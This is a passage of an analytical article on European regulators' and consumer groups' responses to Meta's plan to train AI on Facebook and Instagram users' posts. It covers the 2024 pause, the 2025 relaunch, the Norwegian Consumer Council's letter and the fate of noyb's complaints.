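On 4 June 2024, before the Consumer Council and noyb had filed anything, Datatilsynet called the legality of Meta's plan doubtful. In *Meta to use your personal photos for AI training?*, the privacy software company Openli counted Norway "among the first countries to react". Norway's Green Party (MDG) wanted the government to ban the practice temporarily. Its digital policy spokesperson, Torkil Vederhus, considered the plan illegal and thought Meta should ask for consent, according to Digi.no's *MDG ønsker midlertidig forbud mot nye Facebook-regler i Norge*.

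The eleven complaints followed on 6 June. On 12 June noyb sent several of the authorities a second letter responding to Meta's public statements since then. The Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection traced the pause to a meeting with the DPC on 13 June. Meta announced the pause the next day.

### Who got Meta to pause?

Meta said it was acting on a request from the DPC on behalf of European regulators. It said it was disappointed, because it had informed the regulators in March and taken their feedback into account, and it still believed that its approach complied with European law. Inside Telecom's *Meta utsetter omstridt KI-praksis i Europa* reports these remarks and two Norwegian reactions. Inger Lise Blyverket of the Consumer Council said that the pause would not have happened without massive pressure, including the complaint. Karianne Tung, the minister for digitalisation, said the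 pause showed that Norway's engagement had produced results. She planned to ask Meta the following Monday how long it would last.

In its press release, noyb (2024) first presented the pause as a response to its eleven complaints. Further down, it wrote more cautiously that other regulators appeared to have pushed back, and that "the obvious explanation" for what it called the DPC's U-turn was pressure from them and from the complaints. It acknowledged that the DPC had not explained why it changed its mind. In its *2025 Annual Report* (2026), noyb dropped these qualifications and wrote that the complaints had "prompted" the DPC to halt the plan.

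The British regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), also said it had played a part in the pause. In its *Statement in response to Meta's plans to train generative AI with user data* (2024), executive director Stephen Almond said Meta had responded to "our request to pause and review" the plan, after the ICO passed on concerns from UK users.

These accounts are compatible, since a regulator may make a request under pressure from others. On the day of the pause, the DPC (2024) spoke only of a decision by Meta after "intensive engagement", but its *Annual Report 2025* confirmed that it had asked Meta to stop and that Meta had agreed. It is less clear why the DPC asked in June, when in May it had considered that Meta had addressed its enquiries.

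In a later account, the Data Protection Commission said that it had reviewed Meta's initial correspondence, identified issues and raised its concerns with the company. It did not mention the complaints. But Meta had first told the commission about the plan in March, and the pause came eight days after the complaints and twelve days before training was due to start. This timing makes it likely that outside pressure contributed to the pause.

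It is unclear whose pressure mattered most in Meta's decision to pause, because users, regulators and campaigners all objected within about two weeks. The complaint cannot have prompted Datatilsynet's criticism, which came first. The ICO also asked for a pause in the UK, where noyb had not filed anything. This suggests worried users could prompt a regulator to act without noyb's help, although Meta may have found it simpler to stop everywhere at once.

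Unlike ordinary enquiries, the complaints formally requested national bans before 26 June. Datatilsynet had banned Meta's behavioural advertising the year before, so Meta and the DPC had reason to take such a request seriously. It is not known whether they discussed it. Blyverket's version is the easiest to defend, because she named the complaint as one source of pressure among others. Tung's is plausible with regard to Datatilsynet's early criticism, but people objected in many other countries too.

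### No urgency left

Max Schrems welcomed the pause but did not consider Meta's commitment legally binding, because the company had not changed its privacy policy. Meta changed the policy on 26 June, the date it had originally announced. According to the Hamburg regulator, Meta also promised that, before any training began, it would inform users and explain how they could object.

The pause weakened the requests for urgent bans. Hamburg's authority told noyb on 17 June that it would not consider the urgency procedure. On 21 June the French authority declined because Meta had paused the launch, though it continued to investigate the complaint, according to noyb. Austria's authority refused on 9 August because Meta had already stopped and because individuals have no right to make an authority start such a procedure, according to noyb's *C081-06 Meta Platforms Ireland Limited*.

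The Austrian authority's second reason was that a complainant could ask for an emergency ban but could not insist on a decision about it. The authority could have given this reason even if Meta had not paused. In the Norwegian case, noyb recorded no separate answer to the request for a ban before it learned in September that Datatilsynet had passed on the complaint. Spain had sent its case in July to the Dublin office, the authority noyb trusted least, and Italy and Austria did the same before the end of August.

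For users, the pause was better than a three-month ban in Norway because it covered all of Europe and lasted eleven months. But it also meant the authorities did not have to decide quickly whether the plan was lawful.

### The plan returns

During the pause, the DPC obtained the EDPB's general opinion on AI models. Meta reassessed its plan and sent the DPC updated documents in February 2025. On 14 April it announced that it would go ahead.

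According to Digi.no, Meta wrote that the EU had confirmed the previous year that Meta's approach was lawful. This was an exaggeration, because the EDPB had accepted legitimate interest as a possible legal ground without approving Meta's plan. Meta referred only to the EU's 27 member states. Tobias Judin of Datatilsynet understood the plan to include Norway and the other EEA countries, but said Meta had been somewhat unclear about this. Ísland.is' *Meta starts training its artificial intelligence using Europeans' personal data* (2025) told residents of Iceland, which is also in the EEA but not the EU, to object as soon as possible.

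The two plans compare as follows:

| | 2024 plan | 2025 plan |
|---|---|---|
| Legal ground | Legitimate interest | Legitimate interest |
| Users' content | Adults' public posts, photos and captions; Meta gave differing answers about comments | Adults' public posts, comments, photos, videos and captions |
| Age of content | No cut-off date | No cut-off date |
| Conversations with Meta's AI | To follow later | Included, with no way to object |
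| From announcement to start | 35 days | 43 days |
| Objection form | Reasons required; many users had trouble reaching it | Reasons optional; also available in the apps |
| Treatment of the data | No promise to anonymise | Some de-identification, plus filters on training data and on the AI's answers |
| Objection after training starts | Affects future training only | Affects future training only |

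Meta's biggest improvement was to the objection form. The Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection said that users received a confirmation in the app or by email, and that one objection covered all accounts linked in Meta's Accounts Centre. People whose 2024 objection Meta had confirmed did not need to object again. The changes addressed much of what the Consumer Council and noyb had criticised, particularly the requirement to give reasons and the trouble with logging in through a browser.

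The DPC also praised the longer notice period, though it was only eight days longer than in 2024. It added that Meta had provided access to the form "for over a year". The form itself may have been available that long, but the Hamburg regulator noted in late June 2024 that Meta's privacy policy linked only to the separate form for data from third-party websites. A user looking for the right form during the pause could easily have missed it.

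The filters are harder to judge because the DPC gave no figures on how well they worked. De-identification removes details that point to a person, such as a name or telephone number, before training. Output filters check the finished AI's answers before users see them and can block personal information. Both can reduce the risk to users.

The range of data hardly narrowed. Users also had less control than the new form suggested, because they could not object to Meta's use of their conversations with its AI. They could only avoid such conversations.

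Judin was still concerned about the use of old posts and pictures of children. He also criticised the limit on objections, which covered only what the person objecting had posted. Meta could still train on a public photo of that person if a friend had uploaded it. The Hamburg regulator confirmed this and could only suggest asking the friend to object or delete the picture. Judin said that Datatilsynet was assessing the plan's legality with other EEA authorities. Datatilsynet does not appear to have ordered an emergency stop in Norway before training began.

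### Did the DPC approve the training?

The DPC published its statement on Meta's changes on 21 May 2025, six days before the training started. It said it had made its recommendations after feedback from the other European authorities, and that Meta had been responsive. Agence Europe's headline presented this as approval. After the Cologne ruling on 23 May, Meta was "now authorised" to use the posts, according to The Brussels Times' *Meta starts using data from Facebook and Instagram users for AI training*.

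In its annual report, the DPC wrote that it "has not approved or found compliant" Meta's use of personal data for training. The GDPR did not require Meta to get a licence. The DPC had reviewed the plan, asked for changes and then let Meta proceed. The lack of formal approval made little practical difference to Facebook users on 27 May, but it left the DPC free to act against Meta later.

In the same year, the DPC handled a similar plan by LinkedIn, which agreed to use less personal data and to draw it from a shorter period. The changes that the DPC listed for Meta include no such limit, although Øyvind H. Kaldestad of the Consumer Council had made the age of the posts one of his main objections in 2024. The DPC also wrote that LinkedIn's measures had addressed its concerns well enough that it saw no need to intervene further for the time being. It did not write this about Meta, though the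 omission may not be significant.

The DPC required Meta to report on whether its safeguards were working. In May 2025 the DPC expected this report in October, but in its annual report it gave no new date and said Meta would have to submit the report after completing a training run with European data. LinkedIn, by contrast, had to report within five months of starting. The DPC does not appear to have published Meta's report or any findings from it, so there is still no public evidence on how well the filters protect people.

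### The Consumer Council's letter

The day after the DPC's statement, the Norwegian Consumer Council (2025) sent Meta a letter signed by Blyverket and the Council's director of digital policy, Finn Lützow-Holm Myrstad. Much of the letter repeated the case for consent. The Council also complained that Meta had still not published its full weighing of interests.

The Council's letter opened with the overstated claim that Meta would use "any personal data available on users' accounts" unless users opted out, although the DPC had just confirmed that the plan excluded private posts.

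It also accused Meta of imposing a deadline of 27 May, although Article 21 of the GDPR lets people object at any time. Meta did accept later objections, but they applied only to future training, so anyone who wanted to keep their old posts out of the first round had to object by 27 May.

The Council had a stronger case about people without accounts. The new objection forms were for registered users, and Meta's separate form was for data from outside its services. A person who had never joined Facebook therefore had no straightforward way to keep a picture of her that a friend had posted there out of the training.

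The letter also went beyond the GDPR. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive prohibits misleading consumers, and the Council thought Meta's notices on WhatsApp, its messaging service, might do so. Meta told WhatsApp users that Meta AI was "optional", but the assistant was very difficult to switch off or remove. Meta also said it would not use their interactions with the assistant for training, although the terms linked at the bottom of the page said it could. This argument is probably the letter's most useful addition, because a contradiction between two notices is much easier to prove than an imbalance between Meta's interests and users' rights.

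In one of its two weaker arguments, the Council cited Google Spain, a 2014 judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union, to claim that commercial interests cannot justify scraping the web. The Court required Google to remove certain links on request but did not stop it from indexing websites.

The Council also suspected a breach of the Digital Markets Act (DMA), an EU law for the largest online platforms. The DMA requires Meta to get consent before combining a person's data from services such as Facebook and Instagram with data from its other services. The next day, the Cologne court rejected a similar argument in a provisional assessment, because Meta was not combining data about one particular user. The Council acknowledged that the DMA did not yet apply in Norway and said it had included the point for Norwegian consumers living elsewhere.

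Meta does not appear to have answered the letter publicly, and it started the training on 27 May as planned. There is no public sign that the Council has gone to court or to the authorities over the training since the letter.

### A defeat without published reasons

On 20 May 2025, one day before its public statement on Meta's improvements, the DPC sent noyb a preliminary draft decision on the Norwegian complaint. noyb replied on 28 May, the day after training began.

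*Artificial Intelligence*, noyb's overview of its cases, marks the Norwegian complaint "Lost", as did a list of noyb's cases in Norway in August 2026. The overview also marks the complaints from Austria, France, Ireland, Italy and Spain "Lost". Those from Belgium, Germany, Greece, the Netherlands and Poland are still pending.

The exact date of the Norwegian decision is not public. In the parallel Irish case, noyb dates the DPC's decision to 16 March 2026, but the Norwegian decision may have a different date. This is because when European authorities reject a complaint that was passed to a lead authority, the GDPR requires the authority that first received it, which here would be Datatilsynet, to adopt the rejection and inform the complainant.

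The grounds are not public either. The DPC may have found the training lawful. But the complaint was about the June 2024 plan, which Meta never carried out in that form, so the DPC may instead have decided that there was nothing left to rule on once Meta withdrew it. It may also have rejected the complaint for a procedural reason. noyb might call any of these a loss, though it did not use its separate label "Other Outcome", which is for cases that end in neither victory nor defeat.

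Some signs suggest that the DPC did not rule on the training itself. Its drafts in the Irish and Norwegian cases date from before the training started. noyb answered the Irish draft with what it logged as a "submission and or new complaint", which would make sense if the DPC regarded the original complaint as out of date. In August 2026, five months after the Irish decision, noyb wrote that the authorities had still not clarified whether Meta's plans were legal.

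The evidence fits a rejection that left the 2025 training unexamined better than a finding that the training was lawful, but it is not conclusive. Almost eleven months passed between the Irish draft and the final decision, so the DPC had time to take the actual training into account. noyb was also considering further action against Meta, which gave it an interest in describing the legal question as open.
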